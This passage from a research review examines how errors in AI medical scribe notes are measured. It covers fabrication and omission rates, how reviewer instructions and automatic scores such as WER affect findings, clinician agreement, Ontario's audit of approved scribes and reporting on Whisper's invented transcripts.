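4. A third model settled the 812 cases where the two disagreed, and upheld 195 of them.

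In all, 618 findings remained, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) contained at least one. That rate includes omissions and every other kind of error, while Palm and colleagues' 31% covers only hallucinations in one vendor's notes.

Several of the twelve readings could find the same error, so the 618 findings include duplicates. A model grouped the findings that a single correction would fix, which left about 265 errors, or roughly one for every two notes. A cruder method, which grouped findings with similar wording, left between 352 and 529. If the 265 errors had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 37% of notes. The actual share was lower, so these errors cluster too.

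Another program sorted the findings into 17 groups by similarity. These are eight of them:

| Kind of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 33 | The doctor allowed two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose |
| Invented identity | 93 | 34 | The patient's name was inaudible, and the note used "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
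| Working diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave the advice but no diagnosis |
| Invented dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became 9 August 2026 |
| Examinations written up for telephone calls | 42 | 10 | The note described a rash under "physical examination" |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | An ECG that reception had still to arrange |
| Options recorded as prescriptions | 14 | 4 | A choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions |
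| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | The thumb splint |

The number of consultations in which a kind of error appears is a better guide to how common it is than the number of findings. The 11 findings about the splint come from about two errors in a single consultation, so they show that the error happens but not how often. The missing diagnoses all came from Scribe A, in both of its formats, so they probably reflect how that product lays out its notes.

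The largest group includes both omissions and fabrications. Some notes omitted an allergy that the patient had reported. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That error could lead someone to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.

None of the products had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex, and the only consultation date available to them was whatever their own software provided. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. As Fox and colleagues point out, the lower figure isn't an estimate for a product connected to a patient record, since a record might prevent other errors too. It might also introduce new ones, for instance when the record and the patient disagree.

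The share of faulty notes also depends on which consultations the team chose. It was 43.4% for PriMock57, 28.3% for ACI-BENCH and about 17% for the team's own scripts, so a study that used only one of these sources would have reported a very different rate for the same three products. The results do not support ranking the products. Scribe C had the highest share, at 42.3% against 40.4% for Scribe B, but the order reversed once the team removed the invented identities and dates. Scribe A had the lowest share, but it received transcripts, so it could not make speech recognition errors.

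Clinicians have checked only 33 of the 618 findings. A doctor on the team confirmed 20 of 21, and an independent clinician confirmed all 12 in a separate sample. Most of the findings are probably real, although the samples are small. Nobody has checked the 7,780 suspected errors that the first model rated unimportant, or estimated how many errors it missed.

The consultations involved no real patients, and most real consultations are longer and messier. The study also has no human-written notes from the same consultations, so it can't show whether the scribes make more errors than doctors. The team audited clinician-written notes for its omission benchmark, but that audit used a different review standard, so it can't be used for this comparison. The team sells evaluation tools and stands to gain from finding errors, both here and in that benchmark. It has published its prompts, verdicts and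 transcript evidence, but not the scribes' notes or the product names, so other researchers can rerun the method but can't fully check these results.

### The same suspected errors under a different instruction

To measure how much the instructions to reviewers affect the result, Fox and colleagues drew a sample of 115 notes with 1,295 suspected errors. They had Claude Opus 5 judge these errors again with the same notes, transcripts and settings, but a different instruction:

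- The strict instruction, used in the main study, told the model to refute the suspected error if it could at all defend the note, and to refute it when uncertain. Acceptable defences included a standard abbreviation, a normal habit of note-writing, a justified clinical inference or a lack of clinical importance.
- The lenient instruction told the model to accept the error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

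A "strict" reviewer sets a higher bar than a "lenient" one for counting a suspected error, and so counts fewer errors against the scribe.

| Reviewer | Suspected errors accepted | Notes with at least one | Accepted errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 2.0 |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.2 |
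| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 8.9 |

Changing the instruction raised the share of accepted errors from 9.3% to 79.0%. The model changed its verdict on 902 suspected errors, always from rejecting them to accepting them. Using two models and a tiebreak, the most elaborate part of the method, added only one percentage point to the share the stricter model accepted alone. The choice of model mattered more, since GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the strict instruction.

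About 28% of the notes contain an error that a hostile reviewer could not explain away, and 97% contain something that an ordinary reviewer might want to change. Fox and colleagues consider neither figure the true rate. A doctor deciding how carefully to read a draft may care more about the 97% figure, and a hospital looking for dangerous products may care more about the 28%.

Claude Opus 5 both proposed the suspected errors and served as the lenient reviewer, so the 79.0% partly measures how often the model agrees with itself. GPT-5.5 might have been a more independent lenient reviewer, but the team did not test it in that role.

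Clinicians' judgments give some support to the lenient standard. The doctor on the team and the independent clinician each reviewed a sample of suspected errors without knowing which ones the models had rejected. Both samples included errors that the models had rejected despite rating them important, and the clinicians judged all 13 of these to be genuine. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw overall, and the samples contained no errors made up as a test, so the result doesn't show whether the clinicians would have noticed a false one.

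### Why omissions rarely survive strict review

Under the strict instruction, some kinds of error were much more likely to survive than others:

| Kind of suspected error | Share that survived |
|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 20.7% |
| Omission | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 4.5% |

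A reviewer can settle the first three by checking the transcript. If the doctor said 20 mg and the note has 10 mg, the error is hard to dispute. Judging an omission requires deciding what the note should have contained, and a reviewer told to look for a reason to excuse the omission can usually find one.

To see why the models had rejected some alleged omissions, Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 40 of them. It judged that the missing fact was not important enough in 17 cases and not needed in that kind of note in nine. In ten, it found the fact elsewhere in the note. It judged three to be real omissions, and in the last case it found that the fact was never in the transcript. The classification is only a rough guide, because GPT-5.5 had also been one of the two original reviewers.

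Omissions that the models rated highly important survived the strict review 15.3% of the time, about the same as highly important errors of all kinds (15.7%). This suggests the review rejected most omissions because the models rated fewer of them important, not because they were omissions.

These differences almost disappeared under the lenient instruction, with between 63% and 94% of errors accepted, depending on the kind. The acceptance rate for text under the wrong heading rose from 4.3% to 88.5% in the sample, because most reviewers would want to move such text but few would call it an error if told to look for a reason to accept it.

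Strict review can also discard serious errors. Findings that a plan had been recorded as done were the least likely to survive review, presumably because doctors often write plans in shorthand that could also describe a completed action. Yet the models graded nearly all of the surviving findings about planned tests and optional prescriptions as critical, meaning that the errors could plausibly affect care.

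These differences help explain why studies disagree about which errors are most common. Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings in Fox and colleagues' study, but 76.3% of the errors in Anderson and colleagues' audit, 86.3% in Kernberg and colleagues' study, and 54% and 83% in notes from the two products in Biro and colleagues' study. If omissions had survived strict review as often as fabrications, they would have been the largest class in Fox and colleagues' study too. The share also depends on the reviewing model. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 reviewed the same suspected errors, omissions made up 22.3% of those Claude Opus 5 accepted and 33.9% of those GPT-5.5 accepted.

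Part of the gap probably comes from how each study looks for errors, because checklists like the one Anderson and colleagues used reveal omissions. Products also differ, since the same reviewers found very different error rates in the two products Biro and colleagues tested.

Published error rates differ less when studies use the same unit. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, and the physicians who checked their own notes found at least one in 18% of them. The two studies used very different methods, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

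### When a reasonable inference counts as an error

The strict instruction accepts a justified clinical inference, but many automatic checks reject any statement that nobody made in the conversation. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this choice. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software.

A language model wrote notes from 100 anonymised consultation transcripts, and an LLM judge checked them under two review standards. Under the first standard, the judge rejected any claim that the transcript did not explicitly state. Under the second, it also accepted medical synonyms, standard summary phrases and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, but still rejected an invented dose, a test nobody mentioned or a diagnosis that the symptoms did not suggest. The average hallucination rate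 was 35.2% under the first standard and 9.1% under the second. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

Some statements counted as errors under the first standard are clearly correct. In one consultation, the patient took Zestril, a brand of lisinopril, and the judge rejected "lisinopril" because nobody had used that word. It also rejected "nausea without emesis" for a patient who had nausea but had not vomited.

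Other cases are less clear. The doctor in that consultation ordered a test for ulcer-causing bacteria but never named a diagnosis. The note listed peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux, and the second standard accepted both as reasonable inferences. It also accepted a plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist because medical guidelines recommend it, although the doctor had not mentioned it. A colleague who read the note would think this was the doctor's own plan. The second standard also accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as the usual phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs.

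The same note gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years, the equivalent of a pack of cigarettes a day for 15 years. The transcript doesn't contain his age, and he said he had smoked for about fifteen years but not how much. Neither detail appears among the examples that Vachhani and colleagues use to compare the two standards. The two fabrications that both standards caught in those examples, a family history of bowel cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, are not in the printed note. The examples therefore show little about how well the lenient standard catches subtle fabrications.

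The judge's 9.1% is close to the humans' 10.4%, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two reviewers can have similar averages while objecting to different claims. Vachhani and colleagues don't report how often the judge and the humans agreed on individual claims. The second judge also had a database of medical terms and drug names, so the results can't separate the effect of the new instruction from that of the database.

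Software's inferences can also have legal consequences. Fox and colleagues note that Australia's regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state. The ulcer diagnosis and the referral might therefore bring the product under medical device rules even if they count as correct under Vachhani and colleagues' second standard.

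Doctors draw such inferences in their own notes. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), evaluators found an average of more than one incorrect statement per clinician-written note. The study's lead clinician reviewed two of those notes and agreed that one contained two incorrect statements, but found nothing wrong with the other. One of the incorrect statements described the vomit as "bilious", a word the patient had not used. The lead clinician thought the doctor might have added it out of habit, since doctors sometimes use the term for vomiting without warning signs.

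### Clinicians who search and clinicians who check

Error rates can differ even when clinicians check the notes, because the number of errors they find depends on whether they have help. Fox and colleagues describe a preprint by Bergman, Liu and colleagues (2026), all affiliated with the vendor whose product they tested, that compared AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 simulated consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in only 6.2% of the same notes.

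The automated reviewer may have raised false alarms, or the clinicians may have missed errors. If all the reviewer's flags were correct, the clinicians found about a quarter of the faulty notes. Physicians caught a similar share of planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients.

The clinicians in Fox and colleagues' study, by contrast, accepted almost every suspected error they saw. People may overlook an error in a long note but recognise it once someone points it out, or they may accept a suggested error too readily. A second preprint by Bergman and colleagues casts doubt on both explanations. When ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, their agreement was only 0.24 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. They would have agreed more often if they had all recognised real errors or all accepted whatever they saw.

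Training reviewers on a common scale may not make their judgements consistent. *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, the vendor Suki's account of its test of 84 pairs of notes, reports that the same raters were inconsistent depending on which of two language models had written the note. If a hospital used those raters to compare the two models, its results might partly reflect how the raters reacted to each model's writing style.

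Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, argue that without standard measurements nobody can compare products or track how they change over time. They think companies have little commercial reason to publish safety data, because many scribes fall outside medical device regulation. Companies that do publish can choose their own definition of an error. For example, Fox and colleagues describe a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information, but counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.

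## Whether automatic scores agree with clinicians about harm

Clinicians can't check every transcript and note, so a hospital may want to use an automatic score instead. Such a score is useful for safety only if it ranks errors as clinicians would. For example, a transcript that omits the "no" from "no chest pain" should score worse than one that omits an "of". Researchers have tested this by comparing automatic scores with clinicians' grades or counts of errors.

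### Errors in patients' answers

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, collected 298 machine-transcribed answers by patients, each with at least one error. The answers came from 21 of the PriMock57 mock consultations and 21 real follow-up calls in which an automated agent questioned patients after cataract surgery. Most of the team worked for Ufonia, the company that makes the agent.

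Two eye doctors compared the machine transcript of each answer with a correct transcript. They judged whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition if they had read only the machine version. A grade of 0 meant no change, 1 meant a change with minimal clinical impact, and 2 meant a change with significant impact. The doctors then settled their disagreements and gave each answer one grade.

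The team compared these grades with 28 automatic scores, using Kendall's tau. This statistic takes the answers in pairs and checks whether the score and the doctors put them in the same order. It is 1 if they always do and 0 if there is no relationship. Many answers share a grade, so even an ideal score would probably fall short of 1. These are some of the results:

| Score | What it compares | Kendall's tau |
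|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Shared runs of up to four words | 0.13 |
| WER | Word errors | 0.21 |
| Semantic WER | Word errors, with important words counting more | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of words in context | 0.23 |
| ClinicalBLEURT | Quality as predicted by a model trained on reviewed clinical notes | 0.38 |
| Two-way entailment, three models | Whether each text supports the other | 0.39 to 0.42 |

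None of the scores tracked the doctors' grades closely, though answers with significant errors had a WER about 15 points higher on average than harmless ones. Entailment probably did best because dropping a "no" makes two sentences contradict each other, however many words they share.

Two examples show how a score can rank errors in the wrong order of harm. A doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat, signs of a severe allergic reaction. The patient began "Not throat", and the recogniser wrote "not so". The doctors graded this error as significant because the transcript no longer rules out a closing throat. Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", and the recogniser wrote "it's sitting fine actually", which the doctors graded as harmless.

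Each transcript has two word errors, but the first answer is 17 words long and the second is six, so their word error rates are 11.8% and 33.3%. All 28 scores, including those from entailment models, were better for the dangerous transcript. Ellis and colleagues chose the pair to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The transcripts were also unusually inaccurate, with an average WER of 51%, because the team left out perfect transcripts and deliberately included poor ones. The correlations might differ on the cleaner transcripts that most products produce. The study covered only what patients said, so it can't show how well the scores match clinicians' judgments of errors in a doctor's instructions or in speaker labels.

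### Giving medical words more weight

One response is to count errors only in medical terms. A *medical-term error rate* would count a wrong "lisinopril", but it would be zero for a transcript whose only error was a missing "no" before "chest pain". In Nolan and Burke's simulated consultations, medical terms accounted for 42% of the errors that changed the meaning, so this rate would have missed the other 58%.

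Other scores count every word but give some of them more weight. Semantic WER, one such score, was barely better than ordinary WER in Ellis and colleagues' test. Clinical BERTScore, which Joel Shor and colleagues introduced in 2023, penalises clinically relevant mistakes more heavily than others. Ellis and colleagues report that it matched clinicians' preferences better than WER did on specialised, non-conversational speech. They did not include it in their own comparison, so its performance on patients' answers is unclear.

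In *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023) also doubled the weight of medical words when scoring medical notes. They did this in BERTScore and in BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities to score a text. The change moved the average correlation with hallucinations and omissions by at most 0.02. Extra weight on a medical term such as "chest pain" can't help detect an error in the word "no".

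### Errors and editing time in notes

Two older studies tested which automatic scores correlated with errors in notes. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco and colleagues had five GPs listen to the 57 PriMock57 consultations and correct five draft notes per consultation. Small language models had written four of the drafts and the consulting doctor had written the fifth, but the GPs didn't know this. The GPs listed incorrect statements and omissions, and software timed their corrections.

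Notes with more errors took longer to correct, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 means the two rankings match perfectly). Editing time was more closely related to omissions (0.78) than to incorrect statements (0.60), probably because typing a missing fact takes longer than deleting a false one. Editing time is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an error is. A GP can delete an invented allergy in a second, but the allergy could do serious harm if the GP missed it.

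The team then used 18 kinds of automatic score to compare each draft with the consulting doctor's note, and checked whether the scores predicted editing time.

| Score | Rank correlation with editing time |
|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance (number of single-character edits) | 0.55 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 |
| METEOR (word overlap, allowing synonyms) | 0.42 |
| Number of sentences in the draft | 0.41 |
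| ROUGE-L | 0.38 |
| Overlap of medical concepts | 0.33 |
| WER | 0.24 |

Only the top three scores did better than counting sentences. Levenshtein distance reached 0.78 when the team instead compared each draft with the GP's corrected version. But that comparison largely measures the corrections, and it requires a clinician to have already corrected the note.

The GPs also marked errors as critical if they could create legal liability, but the correlations use plain counts of errors. The study therefore shows which scores predict how much work it takes to correct a note, but gives little evidence about harm.

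Ben Abacha and colleagues had annotators with medical training mark invented content and omissions separately in seven collections of machine-written notes and summaries, then compared 21 automatic scores with the annotations. The figures below are averages across the collections, with the sign reversed so that a higher number means the score tracked the errors better.

| Score | Correlation with hallucinations | Correlation with omissions |
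|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 precision | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| BARTScore with extra weight on medical words | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Similarity of medical concepts | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The recall scores, which measure how much of the reference the machine's text covers, tracked omissions best but tracked hallucinations poorly. The difference was largest on 400 short summaries of doctor-patient dialogues, where BERTScore recall had a correlation of 0.71 with omissions and about zero with hallucinations, so a developer who chose a system by that score would learn almost nothing about how much it hallucinated.

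Both studies used systems that made far more errors than current language models do. Scores that compare words with a reference may be even less useful now, because good notes differ mainly in style.

### Language models as judges of harm

Ellis and colleagues built an LLM judge to replace the automatic scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the correct and machine transcripts of an answer, gave its reasoning and assigned a grade from 0 to 2. GEPA, which rewrites prompts based on the mistakes they lead to, improved the judge's instructions using 248 of the graded answers, with the largest penalty for grading a significant error as harmless. The team tested the improved judge on the other 50.

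| | Matched the agreed grade | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 90% | 0.82 |
| Clinician A | 94% | 0.89 |
| Clinician B | 80% | 0.57 |

This is much better than the result for any of the 28 scores, and the comparison with the clinicians, if anything, favors the clinicians, because they helped set the agreed grades. But the judge learned from the same two clinicians, and might have learned a different standard from another pair. The agreed grades matched clinician A's more often than clinician B's, and so did the judge's, with a kappa of 0.71 against A and 0.50 against B.

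Part of that standard is questionable. The final prompt counts changing "two days" to "two weeks", or "once a day" to "twice a day", as a minor error. That may be reasonable for a check-up after cataract surgery, but not when a patient is describing chest pain or how often they take a medicine.

The prompt, which GEPA had tuned for Gemini, also worked less well with other models. Kappa was 0.59 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.46 for GPT-5. Stronger models now exist, but with any model the judge needs a correct transcript, so a clinic couldn't use it.

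Evidence on judges of whole notes is weaker. VeriFact's 93.2% agreement with clinicians concerns whether the patient's record supports a statement, not how much harm a mistake could do. The omission benchmark from Fox and colleagues does include severity. On its paired test, where guessing scores 0.50, the best of the eight ordinary judges scored 0.68 when the missing fact was critical, 0.59 when it was less important and 0.57 when it was peripheral. A judge using a Gemini model scored 0.75, 0.61 and 0.59 on the same three categories. Scores were highest for critical omissions, but even these were hard for the judges to detect.

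The judges did better on wrong statements, including ones that physicians had labelled. Fox and colleagues ran their best ordinary judge on 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts that each contain one error or none. It caught 51.3% of the faulty texts at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. All the errors were wrong statements, so MEDEC can't show whether a judge would notice an omission.

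In a yes-or-no version of this test, asking the judge to check for completeness as well raised the share of faulty texts it flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the share of sound texts it flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. The judge did not get any better at telling faulty texts from sound ones.

Other research from 2026, which Fox and colleagues review, mostly finds the same weakness:

- DeLucia and colleagues found that LLM judges were at or slightly above chance when they rated the completeness of medical chatbots' answers.
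- Dahlberg and colleagues found that a judge of clinical notes reacted about half as strongly to deleted text as to altered text, in three languages.
- Hussain and colleagues found the opposite pattern in mental health chatbots' replies. Their measure depends on how common each kind of error is, which may explain the difference.

### How far clinicians agree with each other

An automatic score can't match clinicians closely if the clinicians disagree with each other. The two eye doctors in Ellis and colleagues' study gave the same grade 79% of the time before discussing their differences, with a kappa of 0.54. Most of their disagreements were over whether an error was harmless or had minimal impact.

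Clinicians may disagree even more about whether something is an error at all. In Bergman and colleagues' study, which the team had registered in advance, ten outside clinicians judged whether an automated judge's flags were genuine. Their agreement of 0.24 was on Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa:

chance agreement = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of "genuine" answers, if each answer is yes or no. Chance agreement is at most 0.5, so an AC1 of 0.24 means that two clinicians gave the same answer at most 62% of the time. The judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which is as much a reason to doubt that the clinicians' verdicts are a good standard as it is to trust the judge.

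Reviewers agree much more closely on overall ratings. In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), physicians rated whole notes on three qualities, and their agreement was between 0.80 and 0.83 on AC2, a version of AC1 for rating scales. But 90.4% of the ratings for the AI notes were "acceptable" or better on all three, so there was little to disagree about. The physicians also graded the possible consequences of factual errors. Every AI and physician note received "none" for the extent of harm and "low" for its likelihood, so these grades can't be used to tell which errors are worse.

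Written rules seem to make severity grades more consistent. Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of 171 details without a written scale, and the models agreed with a kappa of 0.18. A different pair of models graded 683 details with a written scale and agreed with a kappa of 0.66. Both the models and the details changed, so the scale may not explain the whole improvement. The scale also changed which details counted as important, since grades from the same model family with and without it agreed with a kappa of only 0.39. Both models in the 0.66 pair graded more harshly with the scale than without it.

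Two clinicians, one of them from outside the team, used the same scale to regrade 32 errors. They matched the models' grade on 25 and were one grade away on the other seven. The two clinicians graded different errors, so this doesn't show whether they would have agreed with each other.

| Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two eye doctors, Ellis and colleagues | Impact of a transcription error | Kappa 0.54 |
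| Five GPs, Moramarco and colleagues | Number of incorrect statements in a note | Krippendorff's alpha 0.54 |
| Five GPs, Moramarco and colleagues | Number of omissions in a note | Krippendorff's alpha 0.37 |
| Ten clinicians, Bergman and colleagues | Whether a flagged error is genuine | AC1 0.24 |
| Physicians, *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models* | Quality of a whole note | AC2 0.80 to 0.83 |
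| Two language models, Fox and colleagues | Importance of a detail, no written scale | Kappa 0.18 |
| Two other language models, Fox and colleagues | Importance of a detail, written scale | Kappa 0.66 |

These statistics correct for chance in different ways, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. The GPs' low agreement on omissions fits Moramarco and colleagues' explanation that some doctors write down everything and others only the most important facts.

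Reviewers also differ in how well they spot errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports and caught between 42% and 92% of them. Two physicians who checked MEDEC texts for errors were right 81% and 69% of the time. A score tuned to match one reviewer might disagree with another about as much as the two reviewers disagree with each other.

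### The measures side by side

The table summarises what each measure detects and misses. "Severity" means whether the measure ranks a dangerous error as worse than a harmless one.

| Measure | Fabrication | Omission | Misattribution | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | Counts wrong and extra words, without separating inventions from mishearings | Counts missing words in the transcript, but not facts missing from the note | Misses it | Weak |
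| Hallucination error rate | Detects it, if the judge is reliable | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Speaker scores, such as cpWER | cpWER counts extra words | cpWER counts missing words | Detects wrong labels in the transcript, but not errors the summariser adds | Misses it |
| ROUGE and BERTScore | Weak | Better, in the recall versions | Mostly misses it | Weak |
| MedCon | Detects only invented medical concepts | Detects only missing medical concepts | Misses it | Misses it |
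| Claim precision | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it if the source has the right speaker labels | Misses it, as all claims count equally |
| Fact-by-fact coverage | Misses it | Detects some, with few false alarms | Detects it only as a fact recorded wrongly | Detects it if someone has graded the facts |
| LLM judge of a whole note | Often detects it | Close to chance in most tests | Uneven | Weak |
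| LLM judge of transcript errors | Detects it in patients' answers | Detects it in patients' answers | Not tested | Close to the two clinicians who trained it |
| PDQI-9, modified version | One item out of ten, with poor agreement between raters | Covered by the thoroughness rating | No separate item | Misses it, as all items count equally |
| Clinicians' audit with severity grades | Detects it | Detects it best with a checklist | Detects it | Detects it, but graders disagree |

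No single automatic measure covers all four columns. Claim precision and fact-by-fact coverage complement each other, but even together they need correct speaker labels and graded facts.

### Whether a better average means a safer note

Averages can identify a very poor product, such as the free scribe in Anderson and colleagues' audit. They are less useful for distinguishing between better products, because the product with the fewest errors may not have the fewest harmful errors, as with product A in the audit.

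The throat and nausea answers show how this can happen. Together they have four word errors in 23 words, a WER of 17.4%. Suppose one recogniser gets the nausea answer right and repeats the errors in the throat answer, while another does the reverse. Each has two errors, a WER of 8.7%, but the first recogniser's transcript still leaves it unclear whether the patient's throat is closing.

Jiang and colleagues' noise experiment, in which WER barely rose while the share of unsafe outputs doubled, points the same way.

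Ratings of whole notes can mislead too. In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models*, physicians rated the AI notes as more ready for everyday use than notes by other physicians. The study suggests the raters may tolerate small inaccuracies in a note that needs less editing. A product could therefore get higher ratings for tidier notes that are no more accurate.

A good average score can also hide a minority of dangerous documents. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite a project called Y-KNOT, in which an AI agent drafted clinical documents. Experts rated most of the drafts positively, but they judged that about one in six of the assessments it drafted for patients awaiting an anaesthetic would have a bad effect on clinical decisions. This is only indirect evidence about scribes, because the agent was a general drafting tool.

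## Documented cases of invented content

Researchers can compare each note with a recording or transcript, but in ordinary use an invented statement is usually discovered only if someone who knows it is false reads it. Public cases are therefore a poor guide to how often errors occur, but they show who notices them and what harm follows. They come from an official test, press and watchdog reports, and unproven allegations in a lawsuit.

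### A test of twenty approved scribes in Ontario

Ontario lets doctors and other health professionals buy AI scribes from a list of approved vendors. To choose the vendors, Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran the recordings through their products and returned the notes for medical professionals to assess. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, reviews the assessors' comments on the 20 vendors that won approval. All 20 products had made at least one of these kinds of error:

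| Error | Products | What the notes contained | Measure likely to flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated content | 9 | Therapy referrals, blood tests, "no masses found" or anxiety, none of which came up in the recordings | Claim precision |
| Wrong drug | 12 | A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | Claim precision, or a medical-term error rate if the recogniser misheard the name |
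| Missing mental-health details | 17 in at least one test, 6 in both | Key details absent | Fact-by-fact coverage |

The consultations were simulated, so nobody was harmed. In a real note, a colleague might read "no masses found" as an examination result and decide not to repeat the examination. An automatic checker would probably flag that phrase, but under a lenient review standard, such as the one in Vachhani and colleagues' study, it might accept an invented therapy referral, because therapy is a plausible next step for a patient with mental-health problems.

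The table counts products that made an error at least once, so its figures aren't error rates per note. If every product had the same chance of fabricating something in each of its two notes, nine products out of 20 would correspond to about 26% of notes, which is within the 11.5% to 31% range found in studies of whole notes. The figure for omissions depends heavily on the counting rule. The audit's chart lists six products under "incomplete information" because it counts only those that missed mental-health details in both tests.

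The wrong-drug figure may not apply to other consultations. All the products received the same recordings, so one drug name that was hard to make out could have caused most of the twelve errors.

The test may have made the products look better than they were, because vendors generated the notes offline and unsupervised. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but a vendor could have run a recording several times and sent the best result. The notes date from before April 2025, when the approved list came into use, and current products may do better.

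Accuracy had little influence on which vendors won approval. It was worth 20 of the 530 available points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. A bidder needed 371 points overall, with no minimum for accuracy. The approved vendors averaged 405 points, including 12 for accuracy, so an average vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed by 22 points. The auditors recommended more weight for accuracy, minimum scores and live demonstrations. Supply Ontario agreed with four of the five recommendations addressed to it and partially agreed with the other.

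### The 2024 investigation of Whisper

Public concern about invented text in medical transcripts grew after an Associated Press investigation, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, October 2024). The reporters interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers about Whisper. In one example, a speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady" and Whisper added that they were Black. In another, it invented a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

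Burke and Schellmann took their examples from recordings in which Koenecke and colleagues found invented content in 1.4% of segments, and report no harm to the speakers. The researchers could identify the inventions because they had reference transcripts. Atwany and colleagues' hallucination error rate, which also relies on a reference, would probably count both examples.

Developers reported much higher figures. One found inventions in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and another found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. A University of Michigan researcher who studied public meetings found them in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, before he tried to improve the model. A low rate per segment could still produce these figures, because a long recording contains many segments.

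The Michigan figure concerns transcripts of meetings. None of the press or official reports describes invented content in a meeting summary. The Auditor General of Ontario describes a privacy breach in September 2024, when an unapproved AI tool recorded patients' details at a hospital meeting and then sent its notes to current and former staff. The Auditor General does not mention anything false in the notes.

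Burke and Schellmann were most concerned about hospitals. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using an AI scribe that Nabla built on Whisper, although OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Nabla estimated that the scribe had transcribed seven million visits. The company knew that Whisper could invent text and said it was working on the problem, but the scribe erased the audio for what Nabla's chief technology officer called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that errors can't be caught without the original audio.

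Without the audio, nobody can make a reference transcript, and a claim checker can check the note only against the machine transcript. If the recogniser had invented a medicine, the error would be found only if the doctor or patient remembered the conversation, or if someone compared the note with an existing list of the patient's medicines.

The investigation established that Whisper invented text and that hospitals used the tool. It did not trace any invented passage to a particular patient's record, which is difficult to do because consultations are confidential.

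Zolkepli's 2026 tests found that Whisper still invents speech. Its large v3 version is downloaded about as often each month as the version Burke and Schellmann mention was in 2024. Nabla may have changed its practice of deleting audio since then, but deletion is common. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog post about an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most US healthcare institutions also delete the transcript once the note is final, and that many never receive the audio. The evidence about finished notes has improved, partly because more patients have read their own.

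### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, began its research after people told its local branches that AI scribes were causing errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), draws on 44 stories that people volunteered and a poll of 4,039 adults. One patient, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. The clinic eventually corrected it, but the patient called the experience "very traumatising" and resented being told it was a typo.

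The Guardian reported more details of the watchdog's cases in August 2026, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, summarises four of them:

| What the doctor or test established | What the AI text recorded | Type of error | Measure likely to flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
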